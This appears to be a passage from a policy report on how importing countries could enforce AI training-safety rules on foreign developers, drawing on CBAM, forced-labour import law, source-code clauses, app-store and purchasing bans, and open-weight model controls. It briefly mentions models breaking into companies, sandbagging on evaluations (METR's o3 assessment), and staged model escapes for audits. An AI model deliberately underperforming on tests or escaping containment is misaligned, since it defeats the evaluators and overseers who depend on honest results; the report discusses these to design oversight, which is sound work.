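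A rule for AI models could also use verifiers, although their work would be harder. A steel verifier can compare reported emissions with fuel bills and laboratory records. An AI verifier can confirm that a company restricts access to its weights, but cannot measure how much that reduces the chance of theft. CBAM also has a shortage of verifiers, and an AI rule could face the same problem. A jurisdiction that makes market access depend on an inspection needs enough inspectors before the rule takes effect, or it will shut out careful developers along with careless ones.

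The EU gives credit for a foreign carbon price only to the extent that a mill actually paid it. An importing country could treat foreign safety rules the same way, giving credit only for what the developer's home regulator actually requires and checks. A strict law would earn no credit if nobody enforced it or if it exempted models built for export.

### No tonne and no price

The charge is the hardest part of the mechanism to apply to AI models. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming wherever a mill emits it, so the EU can add tonnes together and accept more from one mill if another emits less. Unsafe training has no such unit, because nobody can say how many skipped tests equal one poorly guarded set of weights, and one developer's careful security does nothing to repair the damage from a break-in caused by another developer's model.

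CBAM's price also comes from a market where European firms already buy carbon permits. No country has a market in permits for unsafe training, so an official would have to set the price for a similar charge on AI models. Foreign developers could suspect the official of choosing a figure that suited local firms.

The importers' aims also differ, because the EU is content for some mills to pay and keep emitting if total emissions fall, while a government worried about escaped models does not want a rich developer to pay the charge and remain careless. If an exporter proposes a charge as a milder alternative to exclusion, the importer's best reply is that a charge would let careless developers stay in the market.

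### A fee on training compute

The amount of computing used in training is at least measurable. At an invented rate of €1 for every 10^18 operations, the model in the earlier calculation, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would owe

(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ 10^18 × €1 = €12 million.

Careful and careless developers would pay the same amount under such a fee. That might suit a government that considers large training runs dangerous in themselves, but it would give developers no reason to guard their model weights better. The government could reduce the fee by a third for each requirement of the example rule that a developer meets, but it would then need the same evidence as under the example rule and would have to do the same difficult checking.

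Countries would also have to divide the fee between them, because a single training run, unlike a coil of steel, can serve customers in many countries at once. If 50 countries each charged the full €12 million, the developer would owe €600 million. If each charged according to its share of the model's sales, a country with 2 per cent of sales would collect €240,000, and meeting one requirement would save the developer €80,000 there. No large developer would rebuild its security to save that amount. A fee in proportion to sales could change behaviour only if many countries, or a few very large markets, adopted it together.

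The fee would also have to apply to domestic developers. A charge on foreign models alone could breach the limits on import duties if the model is inside a phone. If the model is used remotely, the charge would breach national treatment wherever the importing country had promised it.

A more modest fee would only cover the cost of checking a developer's evidence, and the safety requirements would still determine which models could be sold. Article VIII of GATT allows fees connected with importing if they are limited to the approximate cost of the service. Different rules apply to models accessed remotely, but a fee that covered costs and applied to everyone would still be easier to defend than one designed to punish.

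### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure against harm their models cause in its territory, and the premium would serve as the missing price. An insurer that expected to pay for break-ins would want to know how a developer contained its tests and guarded its weights, and could charge careless developers more.

Oil shipping offers a precedent. An international convention on oil pollution makes tanker owners liable for spills without proof of fault, and it requires any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have insurance or another financial guarantee. The amount of cover depends on the ship's size. Countries in the convention check for this cover when a tanker enters their ports, even if the tanker is registered in a country that has not joined.

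AI lacks much of what makes this system work. An oil slick is visible, and investigators can often trace it to a ship. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, so they would not have made a claim. If thieves used stolen weights against a bank, the bank might never learn which model they had used. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base premiums, and one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers would probably cap what they pay, leaving the worst disasters uninsured.

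Insurance would therefore work best for moderate, traceable damage, such as the cost of repairing computers after an escaped model attacks them. The importing country would first need a law making the developer liable, because liability insurance pays only when the insured company owes compensation. The country should also accept sound foreign insurers. Otherwise a developer from a country without a local insurance partner could complain that the insurance rule, rather than its safety record, had kept it out.

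A refundable deposit would not require an insurer. The developer would forfeit part of it after a serious incident. But unless the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the amount at stake, the deposit would discourage developers from reporting the near misses that regulators most need to know about.

### Customs duties on remote AI

Starting in 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. This moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after members failed to renew it at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030 but Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) says the talks deadlocked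 because members disagreed on how long the extension should last.

Members planned to continue talks in Geneva, but IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (July 2026) still treats the moratorium as expired. It says countries are unlikely to start imposing duties immediately because of the practical difficulties.

Whether the moratorium would have covered a charge on remote AI depends partly on what "electronic transmissions" means. According to the World Trade Institute (2026), the term covers the medium of transmission and, on some interpretations, the content as well. If it covers only the medium, a country could not have taxed the signal carrying a chatbot's answer but might have taxed the answer. PwC counts cloud services and software downloads as electronic transmissions, and remote AI closely resembles a cloud service. The moratorium also makes more sense on the broader interpretation,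 since few governments would want to tax a signal regardless of what it carries.

The type of charge matters too. A customs duty applies to something because it is imported. A levy on foreign models alone would look like a customs duty, and on the broader view it would have broken the moratorium. A compute fee that every developer, foreign or domestic, paid before offering a model would be an internal charge, which the moratorium did not prohibit. The same is true of an insurance requirement.

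The lapse therefore removes one obstacle to a levy on foreign models, but not for every country. Many regional trade agreements also ban these duties. So does a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce, whose text a group of WTO members concluded in 2024 (Digital Watch, *WTO Ministerial*). PwC's *WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) counts 66 members in the group. A country outside these agreements would still have to comply with its services schedule.

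A government applying a similar charge to AI models would also have to decide what to tax. Chatbot answers don't pass through customs, and a monthly subscription may cover thousands of answers or none. A duty set as a percentage of the price would collect nothing from an open-weight model that users download for free.

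## Certifying developers or countries, and checking the proof

Under the example rule, somebody has to examine each developer's evidence and issue a certificate. The drafter must decide whether that certificate covers one model, the developer's whole operation, or the country whose government oversees the developer.

If each model has its own certificate, buyers know exactly which products they may use. But developers release new versions often, and requirements (b) and (c) concern the company more than any single model. The security measures that protect one model's weights, for example, usually protect the next model's too. An importer could therefore review a developer's security and internal oversight once a year, and review capability tests for each new model.

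Forestry already has a system for certifying firms. More than 40 organisations audit logging companies and timber traders against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single accreditation body audits those organisations. For airlines and ships, governments judge one another's regulators instead.

### The 2023 proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues want to extend that second arrangement to AI. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards with national regulators and then audit the governments. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The IAIO would not certify companies.

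In one version, the standards would require governments to license models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the example rule's threshold. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

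Member countries would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Read literally, the import bar covers even a chair that a furniture company designed with a model from an uncertified country. Customs officers could not distinguish that chair from any other.

A government that punishes a treaty violator usually loses trade, while every other member shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act. To counter this, Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could certify only countries that had written the import bar into their own law. A member that spared a violator would then risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, the others could drop the condition or abandon the scheme.

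The proposal draws on three models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). ICAO, a UN agency, audits how governments oversee aviation and publishes the results, but national regulators enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight below those standards, it can bar that country's airlines, even those that maintain their planes well. The IMO audits governments in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

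The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and examines whether countries' laws work in practice. It assesses countries against 11 outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls. An AI organisation would need to do the same, because a government can pass a strict law without ever carrying out inspections.

### Why the home government would inspect

Inspectors who examine a leading developer may learn how it trains its models, and could pass that knowledge to a rival company or government. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to discover technological secrets. Their proposal therefore leaves inspections to the developer's home government. The IAIO would check that government's regulator, and would inspect companies directly only if a government asked it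 to, for instance because the country was too small to run its own regulator.

This reasoning applies more strongly to an importer acting alone. Suppose that, under a rule meant to prevent theft of model weights, 50 importing countries each sent five inspectors to the same developer. Then 250 outsiders would learn where the developer keeps its weights and how it guards them, and thieves could try to bribe any of them.

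The home government may want its developers to beat foreign rivals, and may go easy on them. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who observed that a lift might inspire less confidence if its sign said the owner of the house had inspected it. In aviation, the United States supplements international audits with its own assessments of foreign regulators, and its officials inspect foreign airports that send flights to American cities.

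### Careful developers in uncertified countries

Suppose country A and country B have ten developers each. Nine of A's are careful, but only three of B's are. If an importer certifies A and refuses B, it admits one careless developer and shuts out three careful ones. Those three can only lobby their government, and the other seven gain nothing by improving on their own. The United States made this mistake when it refused turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries.

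It may also be unclear which country a model comes from. A company based in one country can rent chips in a second and employ its researchers in a third. Trager and colleagues look mainly at where the training took place, so under their approach a developer might move its training run to a certified country and keep its badly supervised staff at home. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from American customs law. One statute presumes that goods made by North Korean citizens anywhere in the world involve forced labour. The equivalent for AI would be to require adequate oversight wherever the developer trains, stores or uses its models.

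Few countries could earn a certificate at present. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

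The study leaves out the United States and China, the two countries whose certificates would matter most. For the United States, an importer would have to decide whether a state's law counts. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example rule would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but California's definition would not, so the importer could not rely on California to have checked it.

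An importing country can use country certification to save work without making it compulsory. If it trusts a foreign regulator's inspections, it can accept that regulator's report instead of inspecting the developer itself. Developers from other countries can still qualify on their own evidence. The importing country would have to offer this recognition to every government on the same published criteria, or it would again be favouring its allies.

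### Documents, auditors and tests

Most of what an importer knows about a foreign training run will come from the developer, whose test reports, access logs and security plans contain details nobody else has. But a developer may leave things out deliberately, or may not know that its logs are incomplete. Formal requests for such evidence are new even in the EU, where the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the office's requests to the two companies covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Those subjects are close to the example rule's three requirements.

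Importing countries can at least detect when developers rewrite documents later. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the string. If a developer sends the regulator the hash of each test report on the day it is finished, the regulator can check years later that it is reading the same report. Hashing is an old technique and costs almost nothing, but it cannot prevent a developer from writing a false report.

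A third-party auditor can go further by interviewing staff, comparing the access list with the people who actually log in, and trying to break in. Ordinary security auditing is well established, and many companies are certified under ISO 27001, the common international standard. That certification covers how a company manages its security risks, but it does not show that the model weights would withstand an attack by a well-funded criminal gang.

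Auditing AI development is a much younger profession. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) called for stricter independence rules for the experts who evaluate models for the EU, noting that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. But he also proposed letting people join the AI evaluators straight from the developers until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. An importer with a smaller budget than the EU's will find it even harder to hire independent auditors.

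Tests of the finished model can reveal dangerous abilities but not how the developer guarded the weights, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on them. Uuk cites METR's preliminary 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR called "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that it could not rule out that o3 had deliberately done badly. Outside evaluators can usually only send questions and read answers, and cannot see the model's internal workings. Uuk recommends that officials test a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, and a version with safeguards to learn what customers can make it do.

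The regulator could also test copies of the model saved during training. If the developer reported that a half-trained model could not break into a network, the regulator could load the copy saved at that point and repeat the test. This is the most direct check on requirement (a), but every saved copy is another set of weights to protect. The regulator should therefore ask for only a few copies, saved at agreed points, and test them on the developer's computers.

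### Records of computing use

Computing leaves physical and financial evidence, since somebody has to buy or rent the chips and pay for electricity. Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and kept them busy 40 per cent of the time. In a day they would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations.

Training the model in the earlier calculation, which used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would have taken about 35 days. If the data centre's bills show only ten days of use, the developer has understated the number of chips or done part of the training somewhere else.

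Such records are less reliable near the threshold. A developer that used the same chips for 26 days could report 9 × 10^24 operations and avoid the example rule. But if the chips were busy 53 per cent of the time, the true total was 1.2 × 10^25 and the rule applies. A developer can also split a run among several data centres, which is one reason Trager and colleagues want data centres to report large training runs and account for the chips they buy.

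Even perfect records show only how large a training run was, not whether anyone tested the model or monitored the staff who used it. The EU does not yet seem able to check these records properly. According to Uuk's newsletter, the civil-society groups also asked in their open letter to EU leaders for the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results.

### Mathematical and hardware proof

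Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove facts about training without revealing its secrets. Trager and colleagues cite a 2023 scheme by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were processing. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun selected parts of it to check whether they led from one fingerprint to the next. The scheme also requires tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors could not check training runs on chips they did not know existed.

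A zero-knowledge proof would make rerunning unnecessary. It certifies mathematically that a computation followed stated rules and reveals nothing else about the data. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. The 200-billion-weight model is 20,000 times larger, and its training would take a great many steps. Proving a whole frontier training run would require enormous improvements on that result.

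Hardware proof is closer to practical use. Some AI chips on the market can produce a signed record of the software they are running. Cloud customers use these records to check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine, and a regulator could ask developers for similar records of a training run. But a record covers only the chips that produced it, and an importer has to trust the chips' manufacturer, which may be American or Chinese.

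Both methods are much better suited to questions about data and computation than to the example rule. A zero-knowledge proof might one day confirm that a developer trained only on filtered data, but it could not rule out that an engineer copied the weights afterwards, or confirm that a supervisor was awake when a model started attacking another company. Importers will still need auditors for requirements (b) and (c).

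### How much the EU can check

The EU has more legal power to check developers' claims than other importers are likely to have. Its July 2026 regulation on evaluations, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets officials ask for a model's weights and source code. But under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient.

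The regulation's list of possible forms of access includes the computers that host the model, but not those that trained it. Officials could probably still get training records through employee-level access, but drafters in other jurisdictions should name those records explicitly to avoid disputes over whether they are covered.

Staffing is the larger problem. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July, and a month later the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and can hire outside experts. The European Commission must consider those experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and developers may object to an expert. These safeguards are sensible, but each one shrinks an already small pool of experts.

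A country with five inspectors could not copy this system, but it could recognise the findings of the EU or another trusted regulator where they cover the same questions, and use its own inspectors for developers that nobody else has examined.

### Who has to prove it

The United States has shown how an importing country can act on conditions abroad that it has little chance of inspecting. American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. Congress went further in 2021 for goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where Uyghurs and other minorities face systemic forced labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026) explains that officials now presume forced labour in anything made there or by a listed company. The list had grown from 20 companies to nearly 150 by May 2026, and the government added 43 more that summer,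 according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026).

An importer can get its goods released by showing that the law does not apply because nothing in the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise, it must prove that nobody used forced labour by what US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) calls "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

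Importers face demanding paperwork under guidance that CBP issued in June 2026. When CBP only suspects a connection with Xinjiang, the importer has 30 days to respond. McAllister and colleagues warn that sworn statements, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to be enough, and that missing evidence about one supplier can cause a whole request to fail. From October 2024 to April 2026, CBP detained 17,651 shipments under the law and refused entry to 10,959 of them, or 62 per cent.

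CBP can refuse goods without proving forced labour, so some of those 10,959 refusals may have involved clean goods whose importers had poor records. Other importers simply sent detained goods out of the country in the law's first months, a customs official told International Trade Today (2022). The presumption lets the United States act without inspectors in Xinjiang, but innocent suppliers may lose their sales.

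The EU's own ban on products of forced labour, which will apply from December 2027, instead requires the authorities to establish the violation, although they may rely on the facts available if a company refuses to cooperate. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* finds that the two sides' 2026 guidance reflects different visions of compliance and enforcement.

For AI, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the evidence and a small regulator could seldom build a case from abroad. The importing country should require proof from every developer above the threshold, including domestic ones, instead of applying the presumption by place of origin, so that it doesn't have to declare a whole country suspect. It should also use the ordinary standard of more likely than not, because a developer can prove that it limited access to its weights and tested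 its defences, but never conclusively that nobody stole them.

The drafter should also publish what counts as proof. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that the American standards are unclear, both from advocacy groups that want to submit allegations and from companies that have to answer them. A developer that does not know which logs to keep may not find out that some are missing until training has finished, when nobody can recreate them.

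Until 2015, an older part of the same American law had an exception that admitted goods made with forced labour if domestic producers could not meet demand. As more manufacturing moved abroad, the exception covered more goods, and customs officers stopped no products under the law between 2000 and 2015. A country without its own AI developers will be tempted to adopt the same exception, which would exempt nearly every model the rule was meant to cover.

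### Promises not to demand source code

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Software companies fear that a government will demand it and pass it to local rivals, so several trade agreements forbid such demands. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, bars members from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020 also protects algorithms expressed in the code.

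Model weights are probably not source code, because nobody writes them and a programmer cannot read them as instructions. But the program that ran the training is source code, and so is the software that monitors the developer's staff. The USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, so a developer probably could not protect its weights by arguing that they contain an algorithm.

The exceptions differ from one agreement to another:

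- The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and leaves out software for critical infrastructure. Governments may still require changes to source code that make it comply with their laws.
- Under the USMCA, a regulator may demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from disclosure.
- The EU's agreement with Britain has an exception for regulators protecting the public safety of users online. It also confirms that the general exceptions can apply to certification procedures.

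An importing country bound by the USMCA could probably demand code when it had reason to doubt a particular developer. Its case would be weaker if it demanded code from every developer before launch, since the word "specific" would then mean very little. The British exception fits misuse by customers better than theft of the weights, because people harmed through stolen weights may never have used the developer's service.

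These source-code clauses protect only companies from countries that signed the agreement. The United States and China are not in the CPTPP, so a member can ask an American parent company for its source code without breaking that agreement, though a subsidiary in another member country might claim protection for software it owns. The United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in the WTO's electronic-commerce talks in 2023, and the text members concluded in 2024 does not include one.

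The example rule can mostly avoid the problem, because test results, access logs and the report of an attempted break-in are not source code. An auditor who needs to examine the monitoring software can read it at the developer's office and report only whether it works.

### An evidence file for the example rule

The regulator could publish the following list and require the same file from domestic and foreign developers. The list includes containment, which the rule's wording should cover.

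| Subject | What the developer files | How the regulator checks | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and size of the model | Hash of the final weights, number and type of chips, dates and places of training | Recalculates the operations and compares them with data-centre bills | Undeclared chips, and runs close to the threshold |
| (a) Tests during training | Test plan dated before training, hashes of each report, decisions taken after each result | Repeats selected tests on saved copies of the model | Tests the developer left out, or a model that deliberately did badly |
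| Containment of tests | Map of network connections, log of outgoing traffic, live alerts | Auditor tries to reach the internet from the test environment | Software flaws that nobody has found |
| (b) Protection of weights | List of people and programs with access, login records, report of a hired break-in | Auditor interviews staff and repeats part of the break-in | Undetected theft, or thieves better than the hired team |
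| (c) Oversight of internal use | Register of unreleased models, monitoring records, name of the person who can stop a model | Auditor stages a simulated escape and follows alerts to the decisions they led to | Use outside the monitored systems |

Auditors need not read every record. Suppose 5 per cent of the entries in a very long access log are false or lack the required approval, and an auditor picks 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is

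1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent.

With 30 entries the chance is about 79 per cent. Sampling lets a small team examine a large developer if the auditor can recognise a bad entry and the log is complete. The best protection against an incomplete log is staff who know about a second, unofficial one, so the importer should accept reports from foreign employees and keep their names secret.

A file this detailed would also help a thief. CBP's objection to redacted records would be a bad rule here, because a description of a developer's defences is more dangerous when 50 governments hold copies than when one office does. The regulator would never need its own copy of the weights. The developer could send it an index and the hashes, and keep the most sensitive documents where an approved auditor can read them.

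The regulator should give a developer 30 days to fill gaps in its file before refusing its model, and longer if an auditor has to visit. An executive should sign the file and face a penalty for knowingly false statements. That penalty is a weak deterrent for an executive who never enters the country, so the local representative should be liable for a fine too. If the developer discovers a mistake and reports it before anyone else does, the penalty should be lower, as American customs law already allows for importers who disclose their own violations.

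## Keeping an excluded model out of the market

Once a regulator has refused a model, someone has to keep it from customers. Customs officers can hold a container of shrimp or steel, but most models reach customers over the internet. At two bytes per weight, the 200-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation takes up about 400 gigabytes, which an office connection of one gigabit per second can download in under an hour.

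### Digital teeth from Pakistan

This problem arose under American import law in a dispute over clear plastic aligners, which patients wear in sequence to straighten their teeth. ClearCorrect's American company scanned a model of the patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate worked out each intermediate position of the teeth and sent digital models back over the internet. The American company then 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners over them. A rival, Align Technology, complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can act against imported "articles" that infringe American patents.

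In April 2014 the Commission decided that the transmissions were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop them, partly because the affiliate had used a patented method in Pakistan to make the digital models. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision two to one in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015). It concluded that "articles" meant "material things" after consulting dictionaries from around 1922, when Congress first used the word in an earlier version of the law. It also noted that the data had not arrived on a disc or thumb drive. The full court later declined to rehear the case (Beise, 2016, *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*).

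The ruling interprets one American statute, and another country could include electronic transmissions in its own. The example rule doesn't need to, because it forbids offering a model rather than importing one. But customs officers couldn't inspect a downloaded model under any statute, since the file crosses the border as encrypted data mixed with other traffic. Even the Commission, which believed it had the power to act, addressed its order to a company. Customs officers can still stop a phone that contains an excluded model, but the manufacturer could ship the phone without the model and have it download the file when first switched on. The rule should therefore also cover models that a device installs later.

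### The developer and the app stores

The simplest measure is to order the developer to withdraw the model, which the EU already has the legal power to do. The developer can comply within days by refusing local payment cards and blocking local internet addresses. It will usually obey if it has staff, a representative or other business in the country, but may ignore the order if it has none of these.

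Some customers will reach an excluded model even if its developer obeys the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country, and a foreign reseller can buy access and pass it on. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, but people there have used both methods to reach the models.

Apple and Google control most app installations on phones outside China, so a government can restrict an app for most phone users by writing to those two companies. Several governments restricted the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

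In South Korea, about 1.2 million people used DeepSeek's app in one week of January. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February, after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them on 28 April. The suspension could slow the app's growth, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it from their stores.

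These regulators worried about where users' data went. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Italian order. A business that used Microsoft's copy did not have to send its data to DeepSeek, which largely resolved the privacy concern. But Microsoft's copy had the same training as DeepSeek's, so a rule about training would have to exclude both.

### Cloud hosts and payment services

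Cloud hosts rent out computers and often offer a catalogue of ready-to-use models. A host can remove an excluded model from its catalogue quickly and cheaply. Checking what customers run on rented machines is far more intrusive, and a bank that rents a server expects the host not to look. The importing country could require hosts to remove excluded models from their catalogues and to act against particular services the regulator identifies, without requiring them to search every machine. Customers could still run an excluded model privately or rent a server abroad.

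A government can also reach a foreign seller through payment services. In 2006 the US Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting most payments for illegal online bets and required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking them. A similar law for AI would stop customers from subscribing directly to an excluded model. It would not affect a free chatbot, and a bank could not tell which model a reseller was using if the bill said only "software". Banks that face penalties for failing to block a prohibited payment may also refuse lawful ones, so the regulator should give them a list of the sellers to block.

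### Business users and public purchasing

A rule could be enforced against hospitals, banks and software companies because they have local premises and often licences they could lose. The example rule forbids offering a model, so the drafter would have to add a ban on businesses using one that the regulator has refused. Inspectors who already visit banks could check compliance. The main burden would be record-keeping, because a company would have to find out which models its suppliers use, and a supplier can switch models overnight.

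Employees may ignore the ban. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes suspected use and does not show how many employees were involved, but it suggests that a written ban is not enough.

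Governments have the most control over their own purchases. Trade law also gives them more freedom there, because the main obligations in GATT and GATS do not cover what a government buys for its own use. A separate WTO agreement covers such purchases, but only some members have joined it.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this power against DeepSeek. Its order, dated 24 July 2026, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department did not publish it until 20 October (EconoTimes, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*, 2026). Its reasons include the transfer of data to China, possible malware and the risk to federal computer systems (Johnson, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Even this limited ban came well over a year after Congressman Josh Gottheimer called DeepSeek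 "a five-alarm national security fire" in February 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025).

The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, and agencies have 60 days to apply for an exception, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Those tools may be hard to find, because a supplier need not advertise which model it uses. The order does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

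Purchasing rules can also bind contractors. Department of Homeland Security rules keep TikTok off contractors' information technology as well as the government's. In 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of endangering the military, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from the government's main purchasing schedule. Contractors might also have to certify that they don't use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company said should affect only work on defence contracts.

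A federal appeals court backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers then advised contractors to consider dropping the company's products entirely. A large government can thus change which products companies use in their private business without banning them there, and it can do this for reasons unrelated to safe training.

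Public purchasing is a practical place to start, because a government can add conditions to new contracts quickly. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) issued an AI purchasing policy that agencies could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. But a small country's government may buy too little AI for such conditions to matter to a foreign developer.

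### Open-weight models after release

Exclusion is weakest against open-weight models. Anyone who downloaded the weights before the ban can fine-tune the model, compress it and upload it again under another name. Repositories, the websites that host models for download, can easily delete the original page, but finding the copies is harder. By 2025 the largest repository, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others, according to Gomes. That figure is a poor measure of use because nobody can count the copies running on private machines.

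A repository could search for files with the same hash as the excluded model, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the hash. An inspector who obtains the file can often still recognise a renamed model by its weights, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. If the model runs on a private server, the inspector may see only its answers.

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, but most models that the example rule covers would be too big. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the 200-billion-weight model needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, several times what a typical laptop has. But a company could run it on one powerful server, and an individual could rent a server abroad.

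Distillation trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, which can give it some of the large model's abilities. DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1, the smallest with about 1.5 billion weights. Distillation takes far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the example rule could exclude a large model and still admit smaller models distilled from it. The drafter could count the original model's training towards the total for any model derived from it. This is easy to defend for a fine-tuned copy, which is largely the original model's weights, but harder for a distilled model, which may contain none of them.

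Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards places where nobody is watching. He points to the survey of prohibited AI tools and to a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in 2024 and 2025. These show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion outweighs the use the restrictions prevent. The example rule would also leave other models on sale, so most customers would have little reason to break the law. His argument is stronger for poorer countries, where a free model may be the only advanced one people can afford.

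Exclusion would therefore mainly bind hospitals, banks and other organisations that expect audits or lawsuits. A criminal who wanted to use the model for break-ins would ignore it. That would defeat a rule meant to stop misuse of open weights, but it matters less for a rule meant to change how developers train, because people who download a model for free usually pay the developer nothing.

### Goods and services made with an excluded model

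A foreign engineer might use an excluded model to design a pump, or an accountant might use one to draft a report and then check it by hand. Neither the pump nor the report contains the model, but the import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed would cover goods like the pump.

Governments considered a similar ban in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1990 the treaty's members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members. They later agreed to ban listed products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, aerosols and car air conditioners. Article 4.4 gave members five years to decide whether it was feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them. These ranged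 from electronics, which factories cleaned with CFC solvents, to flash-frozen food.

The treaty's technical panel advised against that ban in 1993. Many of the products held no trace of the chemicals, and inspectors could find traces in others only with great difficulty, using a laboratory technique called gas chromatography, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993). The panel also thought countries might phase out the chemicals before a detection system was ready, and noted that almost every country that could export such products had joined the treaty. The OECD adds that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep reviewing the question.

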